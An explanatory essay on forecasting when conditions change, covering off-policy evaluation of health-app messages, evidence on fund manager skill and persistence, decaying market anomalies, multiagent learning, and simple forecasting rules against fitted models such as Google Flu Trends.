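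In paediatrics, discarding old data made the policy worse. As Li and colleagues extended the stretch backwards, the evidence of change grew stronger and then weakened. They conclude that there were probably at least two changes, and that conditions before the earlier one resembled those at the end. The oldest weeks were therefore relevant, but the search stopped before reaching them. Using only five of the 22 weeks also roughly doubles the random error of an estimate.

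These gains are estimates, because no intern followed any of the learned policies. Li and colleagues calculated them from the interns' responses to random messages, assuming that nothing changed during the last four weeks. They report averages over ten splits of the data without standard errors, so it is hard to tell whether a difference of 40 or even 130 steps is more than noise.

The search also involves up to 14 tests for each specialty. With 14 independent tests, each with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 51 per cent. The true figure is lower because the stretches overlap and the researchers combined results from repeated runs in a way that makes false alarms rarer. But a designer who needs an overall error rate of 5 per cent can't assume that this search provides it.

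### What a failure to reject leaves open

The test found no change in family practice, the smallest group, and signs of at least two changes in paediatrics, the largest. Three groups are too few to establish a pattern, but we would expect these results if the test missed changes in smaller groups.

Suppose an app's messages add 300 steps a day for the first five weeks and then stop working completely. The app has 100 users, each with a one in four chance of getting messages in any week, so five weeks provide 125 user-weeks with messages and 375 without. If daily step counts, averaged over a week, have a standard deviation of 2,500 and all user-weeks are independent, the estimated effect of messages over five weeks has a standard error of

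2,500 × √(1/125 + 1/375) ≈ 258 steps.

The difference between two such estimates has a standard error of 258 × √2, or about 365 steps. A test at the 5 per cent level, comparing weeks 1 to 5 with weeks 6 to 10, rejects the hypothesis of no change only if the estimates differ by more than 1.96 × 365, or about 716 steps. The true difference is 300, so the test has only a 13 per cent chance of detecting that the messages have stopped working. For an 80 per cent chance, the app would need about 1,160 users.

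A failure to reject should barely reassure a designer who thought beforehand that such a change was as likely as no change. The test fails to reject 87 per cent of the time if the messages have stopped working and 95 per cent of the time if nothing has changed, so the probability of a change falls only from 50 per cent to 48 per cent. Reporting how large a change is consistent with the data would be more informative. Even if the estimated effect were identical in both periods, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the change would run from a loss of 716 steps to a gain of 716.

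More data would solve this problem, but it wouldn't rule out a change next week. Suppose we knew that nothing changed in the 22 weeks. If the probability of a change were the same every week, a weekly probability of 12.7 per cent would still produce 22 weeks without a change one time in 20. At that rate, there is a 42 per cent chance of a change in the following four weeks. The calculation also depends on the weekly probability staying fixed, which it wouldn't if the hospital were about to introduce a new shift system.

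### When past treatment has altered the patients

The learned policies might also do worse than their estimates because the interns' states, as Li and colleagues define them, don't include how many messages each intern has already had. Without that count, if interns grow tired of messages, the effect looks like a change over time with an outside cause. A policy that sends messages more often than one week in four may tire interns faster than the trial did. This is active change, in the terms used earlier, and recent data collected under the old policy doesn't show how fast the new one would cause it.

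Suppose an app has a one-in-four chance each month of sending a user messages. Messages initially add 400 steps a day, but every month with messages permanently cuts the user's response by 10 per cent. Under this policy the response shrinks by an average of 2.5 per cent a month, so after a year it is about 295 steps. Extending the trend gives about 218 steps after another year, which is correct if the app continues as before. If it starts sending messages every month, the response will fall by 10 per cent a month and end the second year at about 83 steps.

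Off-policy evaluation judges one policy with data gathered under another. Chandak and colleagues developed a method called OPEN that does this while allowing for both active and passive change. It begins with importance weighting, a standard technique that gives more weight to the parts of the record that resemble the new policy. The weight is the probability of the recorded action under the new policy, divided by its probability under the old one. If the old policy sent messages in a given month with probability 0.25 and the new one sends them every month, a month with messages gets a weight of 1/0.25 = 4 and a month without them gets zero. The weighted average estimates how well the new policy would have done at each point in the past.

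These estimates alone would still show the slow decline of 2.5 per cent a month, because the old policy determined how tired the users were. So Chandak and colleagues apply a weight for the previous period as well. Let J(π, i) be the expected reward of the new policy π in period i, let Ĵ(π, i) be its importance-weighted estimate, and let ρ_i be the weight for the actions in period i. They prove that, for any given situation in period i,

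expected J(π, i + 1) if the app follows π in period i = expected value of ρ_i × Ĵ(π, i + 1) in the recorded data.

In the example, a month counts only if the app sent messages in both that month and the month before, and each month that counts gets a weight of 16. Comparing the response in those months with the response a month earlier shows the 10 per cent fall. If the app will keep its old policy, all the weights are 1 and there is no need to separate active from passive change.

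Large weights make the estimates very noisy because a small part of the record then determines most of the result. If an evaluation period lasts four weeks and the app decides every week, a period with messages in all four weeks gets a weight of 256. On average, fewer than two of the 477 interns in the three specialties would have had such a run by chance in any given four weeks.

Noise also distorts the estimated rate of change. Suppose next month's expected reward is always 0.9 times this month's, and we estimate that ratio by regressing each month's estimate on the one before. If the variance of the noise in these estimates is half the average squared reward, the regression will give a ratio of 0.9/(1 + 0.5) = 0.6, however much data we have. We would then predict a monthly fall of 40 per cent instead of 10 per cent.

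Chandak and colleagues correct this with a technique from economics called instrumental variables. Before the main regression, they replace each month's noisy estimate with the value predicted from the month before. The noise in one month's estimate is uncorrelated with the previous estimate, so it no longer biases the ratio downward. They prove that the method recovers the true ratio as data accumulate, provided the relation is linear and successive estimates are correlated. The old policy must also have had a reasonable chance of taking every action that the new one would take, so the method can't evaluate sending messages at night if the app has never done so.

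### Simulated patients, cars and ambulances

Chandak and colleagues tested OPEN in four simulated settings, with 30 trials for each speed of change. The first was the walking and running robot. The second was a car whose engine weakens the faster it is driven. In the third, the bodies of patients with type 1 diabetes switched back and forth between two known conditions, which affected how they absorbed glucose and responded to insulin. The fourth was a fleet of air ambulances in a conflict zone, where the rate of urgent calls rose and fell and each ambulance became slower with use.

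A standard method that assumes no change was accurate when conditions were stable, but its errors grew as conditions changed faster. A method that fits a trend and attributes it to outside causes did better, and OPEN usually did better still. In the robot setting, the old policy mostly walked and the new one mostly ran. OPEN correctly predicted that performance would fall faster under the new policy than it had in the past, which extending the old trend would have missed. But when conditions changed quickly, OPEN's estimates sometimes varied so much that its overall error was large.

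OPEN also beat the trend method on the diabetes simulator, where the changes were entirely passive. Chandak and colleagues attribute this to the trend method's greater sensitivity to its settings. The experiment doesn't test how OPEN performs when treatment alters the patients, and the evidence for that comes from simulated machines. OPEN also gives a single best estimate without a confidence interval, and its developers say that using it as it stands where safety is critical would be "irresponsible".

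### If the way things change is not stable

All of this assumes higher-order stationarity, which means that the pattern of change stays the same. In the example with monthly messages, the response can fall, but each month with messages must cut it by 10 per cent. If the company redesigns its app and users start to tire twice as quickly, the old ratio will give the wrong forecast.

The assumption also requires past performance to contain enough information to predict what comes next. One past value may not be enough. If users' response rises and falls with the seasons, the same value occurs once on the way up and once on the way down, and the value before it is needed to tell whether the response is rising or falling. Chandak and colleagues therefore use several past values.

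No number of past values helps if the change doesn't affect performance until it is too late. Chandak and colleagues give the example of an industrial motor that wears out without any loss of performance and then breaks. Users of a health app could behave the same way. Suppose they respond equally well to their first 50 messages and delete the app after the fiftieth. If the app has a one in seven chance of sending a message each day, then after 210 days a typical user has had 30 messages, hardly anyone has reached 50, and the record of responses is flat. A forecast from that record for daily messages will be flat too, but if the app switches to daily messages, the typical user will delete it after 20 days. To predict this, the designer would need other data, such as how quickly users dismiss each message, or the deletion rates of similar apps that sent more.

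## Fund managers: skill, luck and markets that respond to success

People choosing a fund manager have to work with results that nobody randomised, unlike the designer of a health app, who can send messages at random to learn what they do. A mutual fund pools its investors' money, and an active manager tries to beat the market by choosing which shares the fund holds. The main alternative is an index fund, which holds the shares in a market index at low cost. Paying for an active manager only makes sense if the manager's past success is likely to continue.

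### How long a record has to be

In the most favourable case, neither the market nor the manager's skill ever changes. Suppose a manager beats the market by an average of 2 per cent a year, and this excess return has a standard deviation of 6 per cent from year to year. The economist John Cochrane points out in notes on fund performance that if yearly returns vary by σ, luck makes averages over T years vary by σ/√T. For a true advantage of α to equal two of these standard errors, we need α = 2σ/√T, or

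T = (2σ/α)².

In this example, that is (12/2)², or 36 years. Other combinations give:

| True yearly advantage | Volatility of 3% | Volatility of 6% | Volatility of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36 years | 144 years | 400 years |
| 2% | 9 years | 36 years | 100 years |
| 4% | 2¼ years | 9 years | 25 years |

Even these figures are optimistic. After 36 years, the manager's record has only a 50 per cent chance of passing the two-standard-error test, since luck is as likely to have lowered the average as to have raised it. For an 80 per cent chance, the manager would need about 73 years.

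Checking the results every month doesn't shorten the 36 years. There are 12 times as many observations, but each contains only a twelfth of the yearly advantage, while its standard deviation is smaller by a factor of only √12, which cancels the benefit of the extra observations. By contrast, the farmer's adviser, with a steady 80 per cent accuracy, would stand out from a coin-flipper by two standard errors after about 11 evenings.

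Thirty-six years is most of a working life, and few managers spend it running one fund in one way. Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, studied 3,156 American funds with an average record of 112 months. Over that period, a manager with a volatility of 6 per cent would have to beat the market by about 3.9 per cent a year to pass the test. An investor who waits for a longer record also has fewer of the manager's working years left to benefit from. (The same shortage of data is one argument for equal-weight portfolios, which need no estimates of average returns.)

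### Lucky streaks and missing funds

Two standard errors is too low a bar for a manager we noticed because of a good record. Among 3,156 managers with no skill, we would expect about 72 to pass it by luck.

An unskilled manager with an even chance of beating the market in any year has a 1/2¹⁰, or one in 1,024, chance of beating it ten years running. Among 1,000 such managers, about one on average will do so. If they all work for 30 years, about 11 will have a ten-year streak at some point.

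A streak is still evidence of skill. The manager with a 2 per cent advantage beats the market in about 63 per cent of years, and has about a 1 per cent chance of doing so ten years in a row, ten times the chance for an unskilled manager. If only 50 of the 1,000 managers are this skilled, a streak over a given ten years raises the probability that a manager is one of them from 5 per cent to about 35 per cent. That is a large increase, but most managers with such a record will still be unskilled.

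Missing funds make unskilled managers look better too. Suppose 1,000 funds have no true advantage and a volatility of 6 per cent, and the worst-performing fifth close after five years. If a database drops the closed funds, the rest will seem to have beaten the market by about 0.9 per cent a year. Fund companies can produce the same effect before a fund opens to the public, because they often start new funds privately with a little money and open only those that do well. Fama and French call this incubation bias. They reduced it by leaving out each fund's results until its assets reached $5 million in 2006 dollars, since funds in private trials are usually small.

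### What persists

A fund may beat the market without either skill or luck. Cochrane and Moskowitz note in *Luck versus Skill* that a fund can earn higher returns by borrowing money or buying riskier shares, which investors can do without paying a manager. Researchers therefore compare each fund with a mix of passive investments that has similar exposures. The fund's alpha is its average return minus that of the mix.

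Carhart (1997), in *On Persistence in Mutual Fund Performance*, followed 1,892 American share funds from 1962 to 1993, including the roughly one third that had closed by the end. Each January, Carhart sorted the funds into ten equal groups by their returns over the past year. Over the next year, the top group beat the bottom group by about 8 percentage points on average.

The kinds of shares the funds held accounted for 4.6 points of this gap, differences in expenses for 0.7 and trading costs for about 1, so most of the gap had nothing to do with choosing shares well. The kinds of shares mattered largely because of momentum, the tendency of shares that have risen over the past year to keep doing well for a while. Carhart concluded that the top funds mostly held last year's winning shares by accident. The rest of the gap came almost entirely from the very worst funds, which kept doing badly.

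More than 80 per cent of the funds in the top tenth dropped out of it the following year, compared with the 90 per cent expected if the rankings had been random. Expenses were a better guide than past rankings. Each extra percentage point in a fund's yearly expenses was associated with performance about 1.5 percentage points lower, and expenses change much less from year to year than luck does.

But this kind of test could easily miss real skill. Suppose managers' true yearly advantages never change and have a standard deviation of 1.25 percentage points, while luck adds variation with a standard deviation of 6 points each year. The top tenth in one year will have beaten the average by nearly 11 points, but we should expect them to beat it by only about 0.45 points the next year. Performance would show almost no persistence even though skill is fixed, because one year's ranking is mostly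 luck.

Fama and French used each fund's whole record between January 1984 and September 2006. They first subtracted each fund's estimated alpha from its returns, to simulate an industry where no fund was better or worse than the passive benchmark. They then drew 273 months at random, using the same months for every fund, and calculated how many standard errors each fund's alpha was from zero. They repeated this 10,000 times and compared the simulated results with the real ones.

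After expenses, the real funds did worse than the simulated ones at almost every point in the ranking. At the 90th percentile, the real funds scored 1.01 standard errors and the simulated ones 1.30. The two matched only at the very top, with 2.47 and 2.45 at the 99th percentile, and after an adjustment for momentum the real funds fell slightly behind there too. When Fama and French added back the expenses, they found some managers who did better than luck would explain and others who did worse. They estimated the spread in true alpha before expenses at 1.25 per cent, the figure used above. By the formula, a manager with an alpha of 1.25 per cent and a volatility of 6 per cent would need a record of about 92 years.

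Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, found a flaw in Fama and French's test. A fund with 23 months of results may end up with only a dozen of them in a simulated history, and such short histories produce extreme results by chance, which make the real funds look ordinary. When Harvey and Liu planted skilled funds in artificial data, the test had little or no power to detect them. A rival method, by Kosowski and colleagues, often detected skill where there was none. With the problem corrected, the evidence for skill lies between the two methods' results. The top managers may therefore be better than Fama and French's results suggest, but they are no easier to identify.

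### A scorecard from an index company

The latest figures are in *U.S. Persistence Scorecard* (Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues, 2026), which covers results up to the end of 2025. Its publisher, S&P Dow Jones Indices, compiles the S&P 500 and earns licence fees from index funds, so it has a commercial interest in showing that active managers do badly. However, the data come from a University of Chicago database that includes closed funds. *Measuring the Managers* (2026), a post on the company's Indexology Blog, remarks that Alfred Cowles, who asked in 1933 whether stock market forecasters can forecast, would not be surprised by the results.

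In 2021, 334 funds investing in large American companies ranked in the top half of their category. Only 4.5 per cent of them stayed there in each of the next four years, compared with the 6.25 per cent expected if every ranking were a coin flip. Ganti and colleagues treat this as evidence that success tends to come from luck rather than skill. But they also found that 49 per cent of the funds in the top half in 2023 stayed there in both 2024 and 2025, about twice the 25 per cent expected by chance.

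I doubt that either comparison is good evidence about skill, because nearly all of the shortfall relative to chance occurred in one year, 2023. About 196 of the 334 funds were still in the top half in 2022. Coin flips would have kept about 98 of them there in 2023, but only 23 stayed. Then 17 of those 23 stayed in 2024, and 15 of the 17 in 2025.

Independent luck almost never produces a reversal that large. More likely, many funds held similar kinds of shares, which did well until 2022 and badly in 2023. Funds investing in small companies show a similar reversal over longer periods. Of those ranked in the top quarter for 2016–2020, 58 per cent were in the bottom quarter for 2021–2025, while none of the bottom quarter stayed there. The scorecard ranks funds within broad categories but, unlike Carhart, doesn't adjust for the kinds of shares they hold. Hundreds of funds that rise and fall together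 provide much less evidence than the same number of independent funds would.

The scorecard's comparison of consecutive five-year periods has another problem. Ganti and colleagues say that if performance were random, half of the winners in the first period would win again in the second, and that well under half did. But a quarter of the winning large-company funds closed, merged or changed style before the end of the second period. Of those that remained, 53 per cent won again, which is weak evidence of skill but not evidence of pure luck.

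### When success attracts money

In a model by the economists Berk and Green (2004), which Fama and French summarise, a manager's success changes the conditions that produced it. Each manager has a permanent level of skill, but costs rise faster than the size of the fund. For example, a manager with $10 million can buy a promising small company's shares without anybody noticing, while one with $10 billion will push the price up while buying. Investors use returns to judge which managers are skilled, and move money to them until the expected advantage disappears.

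A simplified version shows how this works. Let a be the manager's yearly advantage on a very small fund, f the fee and q the fund's size in billions of dollars. If every extra billion lowers returns by k percentage points, investors can expect an excess return of

a − f − kq.

Investors keep adding money until they no longer expect to beat the market, when the fund's size is q = (a − f)/k. With a = 4, f = 1 and k = 1, the fund grows to $3 billion. When it held only $500 million, its investors could expect to beat the market by 2.5 per cent a year. At $3 billion they can expect only to match it, although the manager is as skilled as before.

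A less skilled manager, with a = 2, has a fund that stops growing at $1 billion, and its investors can also expect to match the market. Investors can't distinguish the two managers by their future returns, but the more skilled one collects $30 million a year in fees and the other $10 million.

Investors don't know a in advance, so they estimate it from returns. Suppose they estimate that a manager's a is 3, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the fund has grown to $2 billion. If luck has a volatility of 6 per cent and the fund beats the market by 6 per cent in one year, they should raise their estimate by 6 × 2²/(2² + 6²) = 0.6 points. They then invest another $600 million, which brings the expected excess return back to zero. The good year was evidence of skill, and investors used it correctly, but it doesn't help anyone who invests after that money has arrived.

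This is active change, but unlike the wear on the running robot's motors, it happens because other people respond to the track record. A lifetime average would mislead a new investor because it includes the years when the fund was small. The investor needs to know how much money the manager was handling at the time of each result.

*Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry* supports this account. According to its abstract, differences in skill last for as long as ten years and appear mainly in the size of funds, not in their alpha before fees. Managers' current pay is also strongly correlated with their future performance. In *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance* (Barras, Scaillet and Wermers, 2010), 75 per cent of funds have an alpha of zero after expenses, which fits Berk and Green's prediction. Barras and colleagues found a significant proportion of skilled funds before 1996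 but almost none by 2006. Growing competition is one possible explanation for the decline.

Fama and French dispute Berk and Green's model, in which funds beat the market by enough to cover their fees. They found that actively managed funds as a whole roughly matched their passive comparison before expenses and trailed it by 0.8 to 1 per cent a year after expenses. They also raise a theoretical objection. All investors together own the whole market, so if passive investors earn the market return before costs, active investors as a group must earn it too. One active investor can therefore beat the market before costs only if another trails it, but in Berk and Green's model all investors expect to match it after costs.

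The losers could be people outside mutual funds, such as individuals who trade for themselves. That would solve the theoretical problem, but the model still wouldn't fit the data. It also fits the worst funds poorly. Under the model, investors should withdraw their money until these funds recover or close, but Carhart found that many stayed open and kept losing. I think Berk and Green's mechanism explains well why success fades, but it is a poor explanation for funds that keep losing.

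### Patterns that weaken once people know about them

Investors can copy a strategy as well as hire the person who uses it. When researchers publish evidence that a certain kind of share tends to do well, traders may buy it earlier and push its price up, which leaves less profit for later buyers. A published pattern can also weaken because it was partly luck, since researchers try many patterns and publish the ones that worked.

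McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, separated luck from traders' responses by studying 97 published predictors of stock returns over three periods. Compared with the researchers' original data, returns were 26 per cent lower between the end of that data and publication, and 58 per cent lower after publication. A strategy that earned 10 per cent a year in the original data would earn 7.4 per cent between then and publication, and 4.2 per cent afterwards. Luck in the original data can explain the first drop, but it should affect both later periods equally. McLean and Pontiff attribute the further drop of 32 percentage points to traders who learned from the publications.

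*Anomalies across the globe* (Jacobs and Müller, 2020) challenged how far this result extends. It examined 39 national stock markets and found a reliable decline after publication only in the United States. Publication alone evidently isn't enough to remove a pattern. Traders may have concentrated on American shares, which are cheap to trade.

It is also hard to tell whether any single pattern has faded. Shares in small companies beat those in large ones by 0.29 per cent a month in Carhart's data from 1963 to 1993, but by only 0.03 per cent in Fama and French's data from 1984 to 2006. The later figure has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points, so the fall could easily be chance, and the two periods overlap by ten years. The monthly return from momentum fell only from 0.82 to 0.79 per cent.

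An investor could exploit momentum by buying last year's winning funds each January and selling them a year later, leaving the funds' long-term investors to pay most of the trading costs. If many people did this, Carhart argued, funds would have to start charging investors for moving in and out, which would undermine the strategy. It looked profitable in the record because few people were using it.

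### When everyone is learning

In markets, as in any environment with several learners, each learner's environment changes as the others learn. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) examines how programs handle this problem.

They use a predator and its prey as an illustration. Suppose the prey goes to one of two water holes each day, and the predator waits at the one where the prey has appeared more often so far. If the prey works this out, it will always go to the other hole, and the predator will never catch it. The prey's visits will then be evenly split between the holes, so a predator that ignored the record and always waited at the same hole would have caught it half the time.

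Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sort learning programs into five categories. The simplest treat other learners as a fixed part of the world, as this predator does. Some forget old results. Others prepare responses to particular types of opponent, or learn a model of how the opponent behaves. The most sophisticated allow for the possibility that the opponent is also modelling them. Forgetting doesn't help the predator if the prey knows how far back the predator looks. Learning a model would help only until the prey notices that it has become predictable, because prey that avoids the water hole it has visited more often ends up following a simple pattern.

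Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, propose that agents should learn from a predicted future instead of the past. Standard reinforcement learning changes a strategy so that it would have done better on past data, which works well if the environment is stationary. Some newer programs predict how others will respond to them, but they often assume that the others aren't doing the same. When agents do predict each other, the result can be an endless regress, in which each predicts what the other predicts about its own predictions.

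To avoid this, Meulemans and colleagues have the agent treat itself as part of what it is predicting. It begins with many hypotheses, each describing the environment, the other agents and its own behaviour. It gives more weight to the hypotheses that predict events well, including its own actions, and then plans using the combined forecast.

This can work without stationarity or ergodicity, as long as one of the hypotheses is true. Game theorists call this condition a grain of truth. If the agent gives the true hypothesis an initial weight of w, its combined forecast will give any sequence of events at least w times the probability that the true hypothesis gives it. With w equal to one in a million, the probability the agent gives to everything it observes over its whole life is at least a millionth of the probability under the true hypothesis, however long it lives and however much the world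 changes. Its forecasts must therefore eventually become nearly as good as those of someone who knew the truth from the start.

The condition is hard to meet when other agents are just as sophisticated, because the true hypothesis has to describe agents that are themselves weighing hypotheses about everyone else. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an idealised agent, an extension of AIXI whose hypotheses include every computable world, can meet it. Their proof does not provide a program that anyone could use to pick shares.

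One part of the proposal does apply to ordinary investors. An agent that includes itself in its forecasts can treat its own decisions as evidence about what similar agents will do. A manager who finds a profitable pattern using the same data and methods as everyone else should expect that many others have found it too. The pattern's past returns were earned when fewer people were trading on it, so the manager should expect to earn less than those returns suggest.

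## Simple rules against fitted models: economies, influenza and portfolios

A manager may expect a published pattern to pay less than it used to without knowing how much less. Under the working grades, heuristics are the recommended method when nobody can model how conditions are changing. Researchers have compared these simple rules with fitted models, whose settings are estimated from past data, in forecasting economies, tracking influenza and choosing investments. The simple rules often did better. But a simple rule can also beat a fitted model when conditions don't change, if data are scarce, so a win supports using heuristics for change that nobody can model only once we know why the rule won.

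### Sudden shifts in an economy

*All Change!* (Hendry and Pretis, 2016) criticises economists for building models that treat data as stationary when economies keep changing. Some of the change is gradual, but the worst forecasting failures come from location shifts, which are sudden changes in a variable's mean. Real wages in Britain, for example, grew by an average of 0.7 per cent a year from 1860 to 1945 and 1.8 per cent a year afterwards. Wars, new laws and new technology can all cause such shifts. Hendry and Pretis think nobody can sensibly give some of them a probability beforehand.

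Suppose a variable has been 2 in each of the past 20 periods and then jumps to 5, where it stays. One forecaster goes on using the old mean of 2. Another uses the average of the whole record and updates it every period. A third makes a no-change forecast, which means expecting the next value to equal the latest one. Their forecasts are too low by these amounts:

| Forecast | 1st period after the jump | 2nd | 6th | 11th | 21st |
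|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old mean | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Average of the whole record | 3 | 2.86 | 2.4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| No change | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three miss the jump because it can't be predicted from the record. The no-change forecast then recovers immediately, but the average of the whole record is still 1.5 too low after 20 periods at the new level.

Economists' models are usually more sophisticated than an average, but many share its weakness. Hendry and Pretis point out that almost all regression models for time series contain a fixed long-run mean, and their forecasts return to it. Suppose that in each period a variable closes half the gap between its current value and its long-run mean. If the long-run mean jumps from 2 to 5, the variable rises from 2 to 3.5, then 4.25, then 4.625. A model that still has a long-run mean of 2 will forecast 2, then 2.75, then 3.125. Every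 forecast is 1.5 too low. After the first period, the model also forecasts a fall each time, while the variable keeps rising. A forecast of no change is too low by 1.5, then 0.75, then 0.375.

In a slump, too, a model that expects output to return to its old path will predict a quick recovery that doesn't come. Hendry and Pretis show successive two-year forecasts of American output that had huge errors at the start of the 2008 recession and improved only near its lowest point.

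The forecaster can still use part of the model. In the example, its estimate that half the gap closes each period is still correct, and only the long-run mean is wrong. The forecaster can apply the estimate to changes instead of levels by predicting that the next change will be half the latest one. After the rise from 2 to 3.5, this gives 3.5 + 0.75 = 4.25. This forecast and all later ones are exactly right. Hendry and Pretis call forecasting methods that adjust quickly to location shifts "robust".

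Castle (2021) explains a drawback of robustness in *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*. The latest value reflects every change in the economy, including those nobody has identified, but it also contains that period's random noise. If the noise has variance s², a forecaster who knows the true mean will have errors with variance s². The errors of a no-change forecast have variance 2s², because they combine the noise in the latest value with the noise in the next one.

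Whether the no-change forecast beats a fitted mean depends on how often the mean shifts. Suppose s² is 1 and the mean shifts by 3 once every L periods. A forecaster using a fitted mean takes ten periods to notice each shift, and then knows the new mean exactly. Over L periods, the expected squared errors add up to L + 10 × 9 for the fitted mean and 2L + 9 for the no-change forecast. The no-change forecast is better only if L is below 81. With shifts of 2 instead of 3, L has to be below 36.

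Even then, the no-change forecast may not be the best simple rule. The average of the latest four values takes four periods to adjust to a shift, but its errors in calm periods have a variance of only 1.25. The average beats the no-change forecast if shifts of 3 are at least 11 periods apart.

Hendry and Pretis compare one-period-ahead forecasts of British output from 2008 to 2012 made by a robust method and a conventional one. The robust method had a much smaller bias and a much smaller average squared error, although its forecasts had wider margins of uncertainty. These years favour a robust method because they contained an unusually large shift. In a calm decade, it would probably have forecast worse than the conventional one. Hendry and Pretis also warn against treating forecasting success as evidence that a model is true. They know that their robust method misdescribes the economy, and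 that a better description can forecast worse after a shift.

Fitted models can also recover quickly if somebody looks for the shift. Hendry examined data on American food spending from 1929 onwards. Most other researchers had dropped the pre-1953 data because their models didn't fit both the earlier and the later years. Hendry added a separate variable for each early year, which lets a model treat that year as an exception, and found that only three years stood out. Those years matched a food programme during the Depression and the end of wartime rationing. Forecasters can use a version of this method that tests for a shift at every date and keeps only the significant ones. Hendry and Pretis report that with such tools, Norway's statistics office revised its economic forecasts within two weeks of the shock from Lehman Brothers' collapse in 2008.

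Forecasters faced more shifts during the Covid-19 pandemic. In work described in Climate Econometrics' *Forecasting Challenges* (2022), Castle, Jurgen Doornik and Hendry recommend robust methods for epidemics as well as economies. According to Castle, statistical methods that extrapolate from recent data did better than epidemiological models at some stages of the pandemic but not others. But Castle warns against the no-change forecast, because it can't work while an epidemic is growing exponentially. If weekly cases go from 100 to 200, 400 and 800, each no-change forecast is half the true figure, so the errors are all in the same direction, as with the economists' models after a shift.

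### Google Flu Trends and the latest report

The best-known comparison between a large fitted model and a single data point involved influenza, long before the pandemic. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), an American government agency, publishes a weekly estimate of the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, but the figures arrive with a delay. Engineers at Google built a system called Google Flu Trends to estimate the current week's figure from Google searches.

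They searched 50 million search terms for the ones that best matched 1,152 data points from the CDC, chose 45 and combined them in a linear formula. They fitted it to data from 2003 to 2007. On data from 2007 and 2008, its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures. (Correlation takes no account of a constant error. Estimates of 2, 3 and 4 per cent are perfectly correlated with true figures of 5, 6 and 7.)

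The search for matching terms was risky because there were so many candidates. If an unrelated term had a one in a million chance of matching the data this well, about 50 of the 50 million would still do so. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) notes that the engineers had to remove terms about high school basketball, whose season happens to coincide with flu season. It describes the first version as "part flu detector, part winter detector". That version missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which began outside the usual season.

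Google then raised the number of search variables to about 160. The new version's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. In the winter of 2012–2013, some were more than double the CDC's figures.

Lazer and colleagues compared Google Flu Trends with a simpler model that used only older CDC reports and the time of year. The mean absolute error, the average size of the errors regardless of direction, was 0.486 percentage points for Google Flu Trends and 0.311 for the simpler model. Even three-week-old CDC data gave better estimates than Google Flu Trends did. A model that combined CDC reports with Google's estimates did best, with an error of 0.232.

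Google's errors were also predictable, since an overestimate one week was usually followed by another the next. Anyone who compared the estimates with the CDC's reports could have corrected much of the error, and the combined model did so.

Some people blamed the high estimates on media reports, which may have led healthy people to search for information about flu. Lazer and colleagues think this can't explain two years of high estimates, because earlier scares had not caused similar errors. They suspect changes to the search engine. Google reported 86 changes in June and July 2012, and it had begun to suggest related searches and to list possible diagnoses for people who searched for symptoms. These features could increase flu searches even when flu itself had not increased. If so, Google was helping to change the relationship between searches and flu that its own model depended on. After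 two more updates, Google closed the system in 2015.

Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, tested what they call the recency heuristic, which predicts that this week's share of flu-related visits will equal the share in the CDC's latest report. They used every week for which Google's estimates exist, from 18 March 2007 to 9 August 2015. They also tested a regression that multiplies the latest figure by one number and adds another, and they re-estimated both numbers each week. The CDC revises its figures after first publishing them, so the researchers repeated the comparison with the figures available at the time, leaving out some weeks, mostly in summer, that have no early figures.

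| Method | Mean absolute error, final CDC figures | Mean absolute error, first-published figures |
|---|---|---|
| Latest CDC report | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Regression on the latest report | about the same | 0.24 |
| Google Flu Trends | 0.38 | 0.42 |

The recency rule had about half the error of Google's model on the final figures, and was closer in most weeks in all ten regions of the United States. But the regression did just as well, and slightly better on the figures available to forecasters at the time. The results show the value of the latest CDC report, which Google's formula didn't use. They don't show that forecasters should avoid fitting, because the regression is a fitted model, though a very small one.

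Katsikopoulos and colleagues also tried using the figure from a year earlier as the forecast. This rule is as simple as the recency rule, because it also uses one data point and has no parameters to estimate. Its error was 0.73, nearly twice that of Google Flu Trends.

For these reasons, Castle's explanation is more convincing than one based on simplicity. Castle argues that a method's success depends on how quickly it adapts to a shift, and that a complex model can adapt quickly if its designers build it to do so. The older data and the searches also contain useful information. Castle cites Doornik's finding that an unusually high level of flu at Thanksgiving, when levels are normally very low, makes a bad winter much more likely, and that searches for "cough" and "high fever" help to predict doctor visits.

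In a reply to their critics, Katsikopoulos and colleagues developed a second rule, the trend-recency heuristic, which uses the latest trend instead of the latest value. Suppose we apply the idea to the growing epidemic by adding the latest weekly change to the latest figure. After weeks with 200 and 400 cases, this rule predicts 600, which is closer to the true 800 than the no-change forecast of 400. But if cases then stay at 800, it predicts 1,200 for the following week, while the no-change forecast is right. To choose between the rules, a forecaster needs some idea of whether the growth is about to stop.

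### Equal shares and the shortage of data

One simple investment rule, known as 1/N, ignores past returns and puts an equal share of the money into each of N assets. Rabbi Issac bar Aha recommended a version of it in about the fourth century: a third in land, a third in merchandise and a third ready to hand. In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz showed how to calculate the portfolio with the best balance of return and risk, given each asset's average return, its variance and its correlations with the others.

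DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared equal weighting with 14 such models, including several designed to cope with errors in the estimates. They used seven sets of monthly returns and three measures. The first was the Sharpe ratio, a portfolio's average return above that of a safe asset, divided by the standard deviation of its returns. The second was the risk-free return an investor would accept in exchange for the portfolio, and the third was how much trading the portfolio required. None of the 14 models consistently beat equal weighting on any of the measures.

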